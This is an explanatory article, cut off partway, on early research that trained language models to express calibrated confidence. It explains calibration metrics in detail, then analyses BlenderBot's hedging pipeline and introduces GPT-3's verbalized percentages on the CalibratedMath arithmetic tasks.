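# Early demonstrations that fine-tuned language models can state calibrated confidence

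## What is a calibrated statement of confidence?

Statements of confidence are calibrated when they match how often the speaker is right. For example, 70% of the answers a calibrated speaker gives with 70% confidence are correct. Meteorologists developed most of the tools for checking calibration, because a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is only useful if that probability is reliable. The same problem arises with language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, because their wrong answers are often as fluent as their right ones.

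Between late 2020 and July 2022, three research groups trained language models to signal how likely their answers were to be right. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, made Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot hedge its doubtful trivia answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (May 2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a percentage after its answers to arithmetic questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (July 2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at the AI company Anthropic to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, before giving one. The GPT-3 study was the only one in which the model itself wrote out a probability. BlenderBot used hedging phrases, guided by a separate predictor of correctness, and researchers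 read the P(IK) number off an extra output attached to the model.

All three groups used supervised fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. For GPT-3, the input was a question together with the model's own answer, and the output was a line such as "Confidence: 61%". A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot establish the correct percentage. Setting a target like 61% and testing whether the training worked both require counting how many of a large set of answers are correct.

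### The definition and three ways to score it

Lin and colleagues write the definition this way. Let $p_M$ be the probability that a model $M$ assigns to its own answer $a_M$ being correct. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(a_M \text{ is correct} \mid p_M = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is measured over groups of answers that share a stated probability, not for individual answers. It also does not require accuracy. A model that is nearly always wrong is still calibrated if it states 5% confidence in each answer and is right one time in twenty.

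With a finite set of answers nobody can check the condition at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. This measure is usually called expected calibration error, or ECE, and usually uses bins of equal width. Lin and colleagues instead put an equal number of answers in each bin, so that every bin has the same weight, and call the result the mean absolute deviation, or MAD. Kadavath and colleagues also put an equal number of answers in each of their ten bins but keep the name ECE.

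The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It requires no bins, and lower scores are better. Lin and colleagues call it the mean squared error (MSE).

The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the confidence numbers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

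Suppose two speakers give the same answers to ten questions. The first states 80% confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 20% in the other five, of which one is right. The second states 50% confidence in every answer. Both speakers are equally accurate and both are calibrated, but only the first speaker's confidence helps separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

Both speakers have a calibration error of zero, because 80% of the 80% answers, 20% of the 20% answers and 50% of the 50% answers were right. Their Brier scores differ. For eight of the 80/20 speaker's ten answers, the outcome was the one the speaker had called more likely, and each of these adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the total. The other two add $0.8^2 = 0.64$ each, which brings the total to 1.60, or 0.16 per answer. The 50% speaker scores $0.5^2 = 0.25$ on every answer.

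AUROC compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. In 16 pairs the right answer has 80% confidence and the wrong one 20%. Eight pairs are tied, and in one pair the order is reversed. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $(16 + 4)/25 = 0.80$. The speaker who always says 50% ties every pair and gets 0.50.

So both speakers are perfectly calibrated, and only the 80/20 speaker has told her listener anything about which answers to trust.

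### What the Brier score adds together

The Brier score separates the two speakers because it contains calibration and discrimination at once, and a little algebra pulls them apart. Take a group of answers that all carry the stated probability $q$, and let $\pi$ be the share of them that were right. The average squared gap within the group is

$$\pi(1-q)^2 + (1-\pi)q^2 = (q-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi).$$

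The term $(q-\pi)^2$ is the square of the group's calibration gap, which a better choice of $q$ can bring to zero. The term $\pi(1-\pi)$ is the spread of outcomes inside the group, which no choice of $q$ can touch. Averaged over all groups, that inner spread equals the spread of the whole set, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ where $\bar y$ is the overall share right, minus the variance of $\pi$ between the groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gets this step from the law of total variance. The result is a split that Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, traces to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

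$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(q-\pi)^2}_{\text{mean squared gap}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base-rate variance}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(\pi-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

The first term measures miscalibration, as calibration error does, but it squares each gap before averaging. Resolution is higher when a speaker puts right and wrong answers into different groups. The sum is $0 + 0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$ for the 80/20 speaker and $0 + 0.25 - 0 = 0.25$ for the 50% speaker. The next two examples are speakers with the same ten answers in the same two groups.

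| Confidence where 4 of 5 are right | Confidence where 1 of 5 is right | Calibration error (mean gap) | Mean squared gap | Base-rate variance | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

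The 100/0 speaker is overconfident but sorts the answers as well as the 80/20 speaker does, so both have the same AUROC. The 20/80 speaker's confidence is reversed, but it still receives full credit for resolution, because resolution depends only on how far the groups differ. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which forecasts that are completely certain and always wrong reach the maximum resolution. The squared gap penalizes the reversal.

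The algebra also shows why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If a speaker believes her chance of being right is $\pi$ and states $q$, her expected penalty is $(q-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$, which is smallest when she states exactly what she believes. Calibration error lacks this property, because anyone who knows the overall accuracy can bring it to zero by stating that figure for every answer.

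Comparing such numbers across studies can mislead in two ways. First, the base-rate term can produce a good score even when the speaker doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On a set of questions where 5% of the answers are right, saying "5%" every time scores $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, far better than the 80/20 speaker's 0.16. Lin and colleagues found that models smaller than GPT-3 did so poorly on their arithmetic questions that guessing 0% every time would have given reasonable calibration. Second, calibration error is sensitive to binning. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, computed the ECE of one signal on one set of 842 questions and got 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

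The same study includes a real case of confidence that is calibrated but uninformative. It used Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, and compared several signals on those 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. One signal was a verbal label, such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", converted to a probability, and another was agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. With ten bins, the verbal signal had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068. But its resolution was half as large, 0.032 against 0.064, and its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147. Ghosh and colleagues found that the verbal probabilities clustered near the base rate, which is a milder form of the 50% speaker's strategy. The low ECE was also measured after the labels had been converted and calibrated. When the researchers asked for a plain number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were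 90 or higher.

These measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Most benchmarks could supply both, but developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

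### Why the probability of a sentence is not the probability of a claim

A language model already produces probabilities, so it may seem odd to train it to produce another. The trouble lies in what those built-in probabilities are about. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its tokens:

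$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the chance that it writes that exact string. A true claim can be worded in many ways, and the probability is divided among them. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model could be quite sure that the answer is Washington and still give each string a modest probability.

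Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found how large the effect can be. One of their questions described a man who had practised for months for his driving test, and asked for the word that fits him. The correct option was "devoted", and the model gave it 0.04. When they reworded the option as "dedicated", the figure rose to 0.94. (The scores of the four wordings they tried add up to more than one, so they are not shares of a single total. They do show how much hangs on the choice of word.)

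One remedy is to add up the probabilities of the paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues generated paraphrases by translating each candidate answer into German and back, which slightly lowered the ECE on their main multiple-choice test, from 0.057 to 0.051. Lin and colleagues note that the method fails on complex claims, because no one can list all their possible paraphrases or even define which ones count.

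The problem is worse for questions with several right answers, because the competing strings are then different claims that are all true. For example, one task in the GPT-3 study is to name any prime number below 208, and there are 46. A model that could identify all 46 and was equally likely to give any of them would assign each a probability of about 2%. Anyone who took that 2% as the model's confidence in its answer would wrongly conclude that it was guessing.

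Researchers can keep the built-in probabilities and change the question. Kadavath and colleagues gave the model lettered options, so that each answer was a single token, and found their largest models well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. For open questions, they showed the model a proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the verdict "True", as did Lin and colleagues. Because the verdict has one fixed wording, the probability is no longer split among paraphrases of the answer.

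A verbalized probability is a confidence level that the model writes out as part of its text. When GPT-3 writes "61%", its stated confidence is 61%, regardless of the probability it gave to the token. Lin and colleagues compare this to a person who says that a vaccine will likely work, which expresses confidence in the vaccine rather than in the string "vaccine". Verbalized probabilities can also be used when a system's internal probabilities are unavailable, and readers can see them without technical access.

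### What researchers could already do by 2021

Most earlier work corrected a model's internal probabilities without changing its text. The standard reference, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), examined classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list. An older, smaller image-recognition network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern one with 110 layers was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high, with an ECE of 16.5% on a test with 100 kinds of object.

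Guo and colleagues suggest that large networks become overconfident because, once they classify nearly all their training examples correctly, they can reduce their training loss further only by becoming more confident. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Their simple fix was to divide all the scores by one number, the temperature, which they chose on held-out data. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing which label ranks first. The ECE fell to 1.3% and accuracy did not change.

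Jiang and colleagues tested calibration in models that generate text. They gave T5, BART and GPT-2 question-answering tasks and judged them poorly calibrated. Their main system, a version of T5 trained further on many sets of questions, got 77% of the multiple-choice test right with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder test it got 44% right with an ECE of 0.222. A combination of fine-tuning, temperature, paraphrases and retrieved evidence reduced the ECE on the first test to 0.044 but lowered accuracy by about two points. Unlike with the image networks, the larger version of the model was both more accurate and better calibrated. All of these results depended on having a list of candidate answers to divide the probability among. Jiang and colleagues left out free-form answers because they found them hard to mark, since a paraphrase of a correct answer is also correct.

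A third line of work let the model decline to answer. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, added a calibrator to a system that finds answers in a passage of text. In this literature, a calibrator is a separately trained predictor of whether the main system's answer is right. Theirs was a small statistical model with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the system's five highest probabilities. Half the test questions came from a source that was not used to train either the system or the calibrator. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference in kind or difficulty between training and test questions.

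The system's own probabilities were unreliable under the shift because they stayed too high on the unfamiliar half of the questions. The system could answer 48% of the questions with 80% accuracy if it abstained whenever its own probability was low. With the calibrator, it could answer 56% at the same accuracy. A calibrator trained only on familiar questions reached 54%, and training examples from a different unfamiliar source added the other two points. With a perfect predictor of its errors, the system could have answered 75%.

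Kamath and colleagues also point out that abstaining depends only on how the confidences are ranked, since the threshold can be set anywhere. A system that tells people an answer has a 61% chance of being correct must get the number itself right. A system that declines to answer also withholds any partial knowledge it has. Mielke and colleagues distinguish their aim from this work, because they want the chatbot to still answer, but in words that do not mislead people about how likely the answer is to be correct.

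### Why the authors call it honesty

Mielke and colleagues open with a chatbot that was asked whether a kilogram of feathers or of stone is heavier. It chose feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material". The error is harmless, but the assurance is a problem for anyone who does not already know the answer. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality holds that people in conversation should say only what they have grounds to believe. Mielke and colleagues apply this maxim to claims about one's own knowledge. If information inside the model predicts that an answer is probably wrong, the answer should convey that.

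Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and not deceiving. They think a system must recognize what it does and does not know before it can be honest about it. In the longer term, they worry about AI systems that have knowledge or insight people lack, and whose answers nobody can simply check.

Lin and colleagues have the most demanding definition of honesty. A model is honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and does not misrepresent any of it. They think this could help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a model could report a mistaken or malign internal state and people could act on the report.

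They also note that calibration does not guarantee honesty in this sense, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without having that person's beliefs. Calibration depends only on the stated number and the outcome, not on where the number came from. Someone who copied the 80/20 speaker's percentages onto the same ten answers would match her on every measure in the table, but would be reporting her state of mind instead of his own. A model could also be honest but miscalibrated if it faithfully reported a bad internal estimate.

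Lin and colleagues offer two reasons to think that GPT-3 was not imitating. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's strengths there differ so much from a person's that copying human doubts would not match its errors. They also think that a model that stays calibrated across diverse questions after fine-tuning is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. The first reason counts against imitation of people, but it does not rule out a model that has learned which kinds of sum tend to go wrong and states the usual success rate for each kind. Such a model could be well calibrated without using any estimate of its own about the particular answer it gives.

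## How was a chatbot taught to hedge its doubtful answers?

Facebook's AI researchers designed BlenderBot for small talk. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained it on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, then on smaller sets of conversations chosen to display personality, empathy and knowledge. They warned that close questioning revealed its lack of in-depth knowledge.

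In a study posted in December 2020 and published in revised form in 2022, Mielke and colleagues examined whether the chatbot BlenderBot's linguistic confidence, meaning how sure an answer sounds from its wording, matched the answer's chance of being right. If it did not, they wanted to find out whether that chance could be predicted without looking up the answer, and whether the wording could then be changed to match it.

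### How sure BlenderBot sounded, and how often it was right

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia questions with documents that contain the answers. Mielke and colleagues removed the documents, so the chatbot had to answer from what it had retained from training. They used the version of the chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), in the configuration that people had rated most engaging.

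Annotators then labelled each reply for confidence and correctness. The confidence labels were DK (the reply admits not knowing), LO (it expresses uncertainty) and HI (it answers confidently), with a separate label, OT, for replies that ignored the question. The four correctness grades were no real answer, a wrong answer, a right answer with something false added, and a plainly right answer. Mielke and colleagues later merged the first two grades into "incorrect" and the last two into "correct".

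The four grades describe BlenderBot's replies better than the merged grades do. In one set of about 1,800 labelled replies, 74% were absurd, unrelated or no answer at all, and 21% were ordinary wrong answers. Fewer than 6% counted as correct, and a third of those also contained a falsehood. Annotators accepted one reply that placed Miami Beach on "the Atlantic Ocean side of the Florida Gulf of Mexico".

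All three annotators agreed on whether a reply was right or wrong for 94% of replies, but they agreed on the confidence label for only 44%. Much of the disagreement was over replies of the form "I don't know, but I know that...", which could be labelled DK or LO. Some labels were odd. When asked which tool sharpens a knife, BlenderBot answered that it was a whetstone. TriviaQA's accepted answer was "steel", so two annotators marked the reply wrong, and all three labelled it uncertain although it expressed no doubt. For the final results, Mielke and colleagues used majority labels and dropped replies without a majority.

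BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the test questions correctly. It answered 29.45% confidently, but only about 14% of those answers were right.

How often the chatbot sounded sure also depended on text-generation settings unrelated to its knowledge. Roller and colleagues had found that people think short replies are dull, so the recommended configuration forces every reply to be at least 20 tokens long, which rules out a plain "I don't know". The configuration also stops the chatbot from repeating three-token sequences. In the first version of the study, *Linguistic calibration through metacognition*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) also tested the same model without these two restrictions. It then answered 75% of the questions confidently instead of 29%, while its accuracy rose only from 5.0% to 6.4%. The chatbot's knowledge was the same in both runs, so a large part of its doubt must have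 come from the settings.

### A predictor and a rewriter

Mielke and colleagues left the original chatbot, BlenderBot, unchanged and added two parts. A calibrator estimates the probability that the chatbot's answer is right. A second, fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot then rewrites the answer to sound more or less confident, depending on that probability.

The calibrator is a small network that takes as input BlenderBot's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes the question and writes the reply. It condenses them into one list and outputs a probability. To train it, Mielke and colleagues had BlenderBot answer 50,000 TriviaQA questions. Grading that many replies by hand was impractical, so they counted a reply as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. According to human labels, 85% of the replies that this check accepted were right, and it accepted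 91% of the right ones.

The rewriter was trained to change its tone in response to control tokens, which are markers added to a model's input during training so that the model associates each one with some property of the output. Each confidence label (DK, LO and HI) had its own token.

In the first stage of fine-tuning, Mielke and colleagues trained BlenderBot to reproduce its original replies to TriviaQA questions, given each question and a token for the reply's tone. A classifier trained on 2,000 human-labelled examples supplied the tone labels. They started with 25,000 questions and discarded every one that BlenderBot had answered wrongly, which at an accuracy of about 5% would leave roughly 1,250. They repeated examples to keep the mix of tones realistic, and they continued to train on ordinary conversations.

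The resulting model changed its tone on command but often changed its answer as well. When told to be confident, it correctly answered only 56.81% of the questions that BlenderBot had originally answered correctly. This defeats the purpose, because the calibrator's probability applies only to the original answer.

The second stage addressed this by adding BlenderBot's original reply to the input, along with the question, a tone token and a token reading SAME or DIFF. The model was trained to produce the first-stage model's answer to the same question in the same tone. The last token was SAME if both answers were correct and DIFF if only one was. At test time, Mielke and colleagues always set it to SAME, so that the model would keep the original answer and change only its tone. Under the HI token, 88.46% of the correct answers now stayed correct. Annotators judged 96% of the replies written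 under HI to be confident, and about 99% of those written under DK or LO not to be. The rewriter was also almost as good as the original chatbot at predicting ordinary conversation.

Both stages have a gap for wrong answers, which make up most of the answers. Mielke and colleagues dropped every pair in which both answers were wrong, because there are so many ways to be wrong. The rewriter therefore had no training examples of a wrong answer staying the same, although about 95% of the answers it had to rewrite were wrong. The 88.46% figure covers only correct answers, and the published examples show wrong ones changing. For example, BlenderBot described the frogmouth, a bird, as a kind of amphisbaenian (a legless reptile) living in freshwater, and the hedged version was "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish."

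What remained was to decide which probabilities should produce which tone. Mielke and colleagues tried cut-off points between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.025, and kept those that gave the highest share of correct answers among the confident ones. They did this on 1,000 test questions, which they then left out of the final results. The best cut-offs were 0 and 0.375:

$$\text{tone} = \begin{cases} \text{HI} & \text{if the calibrator's probability is above } 0.375 \\ \text{LO} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

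The finished chatbot never used DK, which left it with two tones. An answer with a 1% chance of being right got the same instruction as one with a 35% chance. The search scored only the confident answers, so the position of the boundary between DK and LO had almost no effect on the score.

### What happened to the confident answers

When the new chatbot sounded confident, it was right 38.9% of the time, up from 13.7% for the original. Its overall accuracy was 5.1%, not significantly different from the original's 4.8%. Replies that ignored the question nearly disappeared.

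The chatbot also sounded confident far less often. Mielke and colleagues published a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many of the 3,793 remaining test answers moved from each tone to each other tone. The counts below combine sums from that matrix with the published percentages and do not appear in the study.

| | Original BlenderBot | With calibrator and rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
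| Confident and right | about 145 | 28 |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | 44 |
| Not confident | 2,731 | 3,721 |
| Not confident but right | about 37 | about 165 |

The number of confidently wrong answers fell by 95%, the strongest result in the study. Someone who believes whatever the chatbot states flatly would hold about 870 fewer false beliefs. But the number of confident and correct answers also fell, from about 145 to 28.

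The improvement over 13.7% is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.000001 in the paper's test). But 38.9% is a rough estimate because it represents 28 out of only 72 answers. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 50%.

Up to 27 of the 72 confident answers could have come from the rewriter failing to hedge when told to, rather than from the calibrator. When Mielke and colleagues tested the rewriter with the LO token on every question, 0.7% of the replies, or about 27, still sounded confident, and 22.2% of those were right.

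Mielke and colleagues reply that a chatbot with such low accuracy has to give fewer confident answers to be calibrated. This explains most of the drop. The new chatbot gave about 193 right answers in total, so if it had sounded confident 1,062 times, it would have been wrong most of those times.

However, low accuracy does not explain why only 28 of those 193 right answers were confident, since a perfect predictor of correctness would have picked out all 193. The calibrator was much weaker than that, and the search for a cut-off favored a high share of correct answers among the confident ones, regardless of their number, so the chosen threshold could leave very few.

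The same counts show that the original chatbot, BlenderBot, sounded too confident overall but tended to sound more confident when it was right. Its confident answers were right 13.7% of the time, and its other answers only about 1.3% of the time. Mielke and colleagues found signs of this themselves when they searched for short phrases that predict correctness. Replies containing "I don't" or "but I" were more likely to be wrong.

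Treating tone as a signal with two levels makes it possible to compute its AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. For two levels the formula is

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 + \text{share of right answers that sound confident} - \text{share of wrong answers that sound confident}\bigr)$$

For the original chatbot the two shares are about 80% and 25%, which gives 0.77. For the new one they are about 14% and 1%, which gives 0.57. The pipeline made a confident tone much more trustworthy, but it made tone as a whole worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because most right answers were now given in a doubtful tone. This loss comes mainly from reducing the calibrator's probability to two tones with a high cut-off, and it does not mean that the probability itself was a poor guide.

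Hedging may also have made some answers worse. When Mielke and colleagues used the HI token on every question, the rewriter got 7.7% right, significantly more than the original chatbot's 4.8%. They do not explain the difference, but one of their randomly chosen examples suggests a reason. Asked how many Von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, the original chatbot said it was not sure and then talked about the novel on which it thought the film was based. With the HI token, it answered eight (there were seven). A reply that begins with doubt and has to reach 20 tokens can easily go off topic without giving an answer that might be right.

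### How good was the calibrator?

The calibrator had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018, which means the average gap between its probabilities and the actual accuracy was less than two percentage points. An ECE this low is very easy to achieve when 95% of the answers are wrong, because almost every answer gets a low probability and is wrong. The high probabilities, which decide when the chatbot sounds confident, hardly affect the average. Confident answers made up 2% of the final total, so even a gap of 20 points on all of them would add only 0.004 to the ECE.

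A predictor that gives every answer a 4.8% chance of being correct would normally have an ECE of zero. But Mielke and colleagues used 20 bins of equal width and measured each gap from the bin's midpoint, not from the average prediction in it. The constant 4.8% falls in the bin from 0 to 5%, whose midpoint is 2.5%, so it scores 0.023, which is only slightly worse than the trained calibrator's score.

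Log loss is more revealing here. It charges $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the predicted probability of being right, and averages the charges. Like the Brier score, it also rewards a predictor for telling answers apart. The constant prediction scores

$$-0.048\,\ln(0.048) - 0.952\,\ln(0.952) \approx 0.193$$

and the calibrator scored 0.165. It had learned something about which answers were right, but it reduced the loss by only 14%.

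Mielke and colleagues also trained calibrators on less information to see what the predictions depended on. One used BlenderBot's internal states from processing the question, but only its state at the start of writing the answer. For another, they fine-tuned BERT, a separate language model from Google, to predict whether the reply was right from only the text of the question and reply.

| What the predictor used | ECE | Log loss |
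|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 4.8%, calculated) | 0.023 | 0.193 |
| BlenderBot's states for the question only | 0.006 | 0.180 |
| BlenderBot's states for question and answer | 0.018 | 0.165 |
| BlenderBot's states while writing the answer | 0.015 | 0.163 |
| BERT, reading the question and answer as text | 0.016 | 0.164 |

The calibrator clearly benefited from seeing the answer as well as the question. The full calibrator improved on the constant prediction's log loss by 0.028, and the question-only one by only 0.012. This makes sense if replies that open with "I don't know" are usually wrong. The question-only calibrator had the best ECE, and Mielke and colleagues conclude that questions alone predict correctness almost as reliably as the full input does, but the difference in log loss does not support that conclusion.

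BERT's result matters more for the claim that the chatbot "knows" what it does not know. BERT had no access to BlenderBot's internal states, yet its log loss was slightly lower than the full calibrator's. In the first version of their paper, Mielke and colleagues thought the calibrators without internal states looked less robust, because their largest gap in any one bin was much bigger (0.775 for BERT, against 0.292). But they note that this figure usually depends on a bin with a single wrong answer, so it is weak evidence.

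Any of these predictors could learn, in part, that some kinds of question are harder. Questions beginning with "Who" or "Which" tended to get wrong answers, and those containing "city is" tended to get right ones. Mielke and colleagues suggest that BERT picked up on such patterns and on subtler ones. Their experiment shows that BlenderBot's errors are predictable, but not that the predictions draw on anything private to BlenderBot. Later studies tested that directly by checking whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does.

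The calibrator's highest probabilities show how little information it had to work with. It gave a probability above 50% to just 28 of the nearly 4,800 labelled test answers. These probabilities averaged 61%, and about half of the 28 answers were right. The highest, 78%, went to the answer that the pancreas produces insulin. The fourth highest, 73%, went to the answer that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker, which is wrong because Anakin Skywalker is Darth Vader.

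The training and test questions all came from TriviaQA. The study therefore did not test the calibrator under distribution shift, and it does not show whether the calibrator would work on questions people ask in the middle of a conversation.

### What does a confident sentence mean?

The new chatbot's confident answers were still right only 38.9% of the time, and Mielke and colleagues acknowledge that there is room for improvement. Whether that rate is "calibrated" depends on how often a listener expects an unhedged statement to be right, which the study doesn't quantify. Most people would expect much more than four times in ten.

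Readers can also disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used the average of several people's ratings as the confidence that a sentence expresses. Its example is "I believe the answer is apple", which could reasonably mean 30% to one reader and 70% to another.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a pipeline much like BlenderBot's but tried to account for this disagreement. They represent the confidence a sentence conveys as a range of perceived probabilities, with an average and a spread. To correct an overconfident answer, they first adjust the average, using a curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. They then look up hedging phrases whose perceived confidence is close to the corrected value, and have a language model rewrite the answer with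 them. This gives a much finer scale than BlenderBot's two tones. On three sets of questions and five open models, the pipeline improved calibration by up to 58%. However, language models acting as readers supplied the perceived probabilities in the phrase list, so the list may not match how people understand the phrases.

### Putting the skill into the model itself

In the BlenderBot system, a calibrator separate from the text generator estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The rewriter never had to assess the answer itself, and the probability never appeared in the text. Without the calibrator, the rewriter would have no way to choose a tone.

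Mielke and colleagues saw this as an advantage because an operator can change the tone without retraining anything. A chatbot in a sensitive setting could be set to express doubt freely, while one for casual chat could be left to make confident mistakes that users might find funny. They left it to future work to build the skill into the chatbot, so that the chatbot itself would write with the right degree of confidence.

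They cite a precedent from their own laboratory, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to stop BlenderBot from giving offensive replies without relying on a separate filter. Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier to find places in the training conversations that called for a safe response, changed the target replies there, and retrained the chatbot, which then no longer needed the classifier. They argue that a separate filter takes extra computing power, complicates the release of an open model, and protects no one if a user removes it. However, developers can improve a separate filter without changing the chatbot. The same reasoning applies to a calibrator, with hedged replies in place of safe ones.

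Stronger models still need this training. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. The study measured a model's confidence in a statement by asking the question again several times and counting how many new answers did not contradict the statement. It then checked whether a phrase such as "I think" went with the same level of confidence each time, even if a person would mean a different level by it.

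Within one set of questions, each phrase went with a fairly stable level of confidence. GPT-5's confidence was on average 0.11 away from the phrase's usual level, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the usual level came from a different set of questions, the gap grew to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gaps were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. Most of the models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but for many this was largely because they ranked unhedged sentences consistently against hedged ones. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. These models could use dozens of phrases, but the distinction they drew most reliably was BlenderBot's, between hedging and not hedging.

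Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained a model to hedge its own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how far each answer agreed with the others. They translated the agreement into one of nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", had another model work the phrase into the answer, and fine-tuned the original model on the results. Afterwards the model wrote its own hedges in a single pass, without a calibrator or repeated sampling.

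The researchers scored the result by comparing how decisive each answer sounded with how consistently the model gave it. On this measure, 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, improved from 0.53 to 0.77 on TriviaQA, although its training questions came from a different collection. Its accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed, going from 66.1% to 65.7%. On the training collection, where the model got about 22% of the questions right, a third of its replies were strangely worded, giving an answer and calling it impossible.

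Mielke and colleagues trained BlenderBot's calibrator on answers marked right or wrong, but Eikema and colleagues used no such marks. Their model learned to report how consistent its answers are, so if it gives the same wrong answer every time, it will state that answer as certain. Eikema and colleagues chose this target because they wanted the hedges to convey the model's own uncertainty, not the error rate of a set of questions. They also point to two projects from 2024, by Band and colleagues and by Chaudhry and colleagues, that trained models to write hedges reflecting the probability of being correct, which is closer to what Mielke and colleagues proposed.

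## How was GPT-3 taught to state a percentage?

Mielke and colleagues left to future work a chatbot that would set its own level of confidence. In 2022, Lin and colleagues did something close to this, though their model answered arithmetic questions rather than trivia and stated its confidence as a percentage instead of hedging. They fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to write a confidence level after each answer, so the trained model needed no separate calibrator.

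### Questions made by a program

The questions came from CalibratedMath, a test suite of 21 arithmetic tasks that Lin and colleagues wrote for the study. A program generates the questions and the correct answers, so marking is exact. Most tasks contain several sub-tasks, which differ in the number of digits and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"). Some sub-tasks are much harder for GPT-3 than others, which is necessary for testing calibration. The sub-task counts below are sums from the paper's list of tasks.

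| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | 14 + 27; 10,248 rounded to the nearest 10; the next number after 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | 8 × 64; the remainder when 515 is divided by 8; 25% of 1024 |
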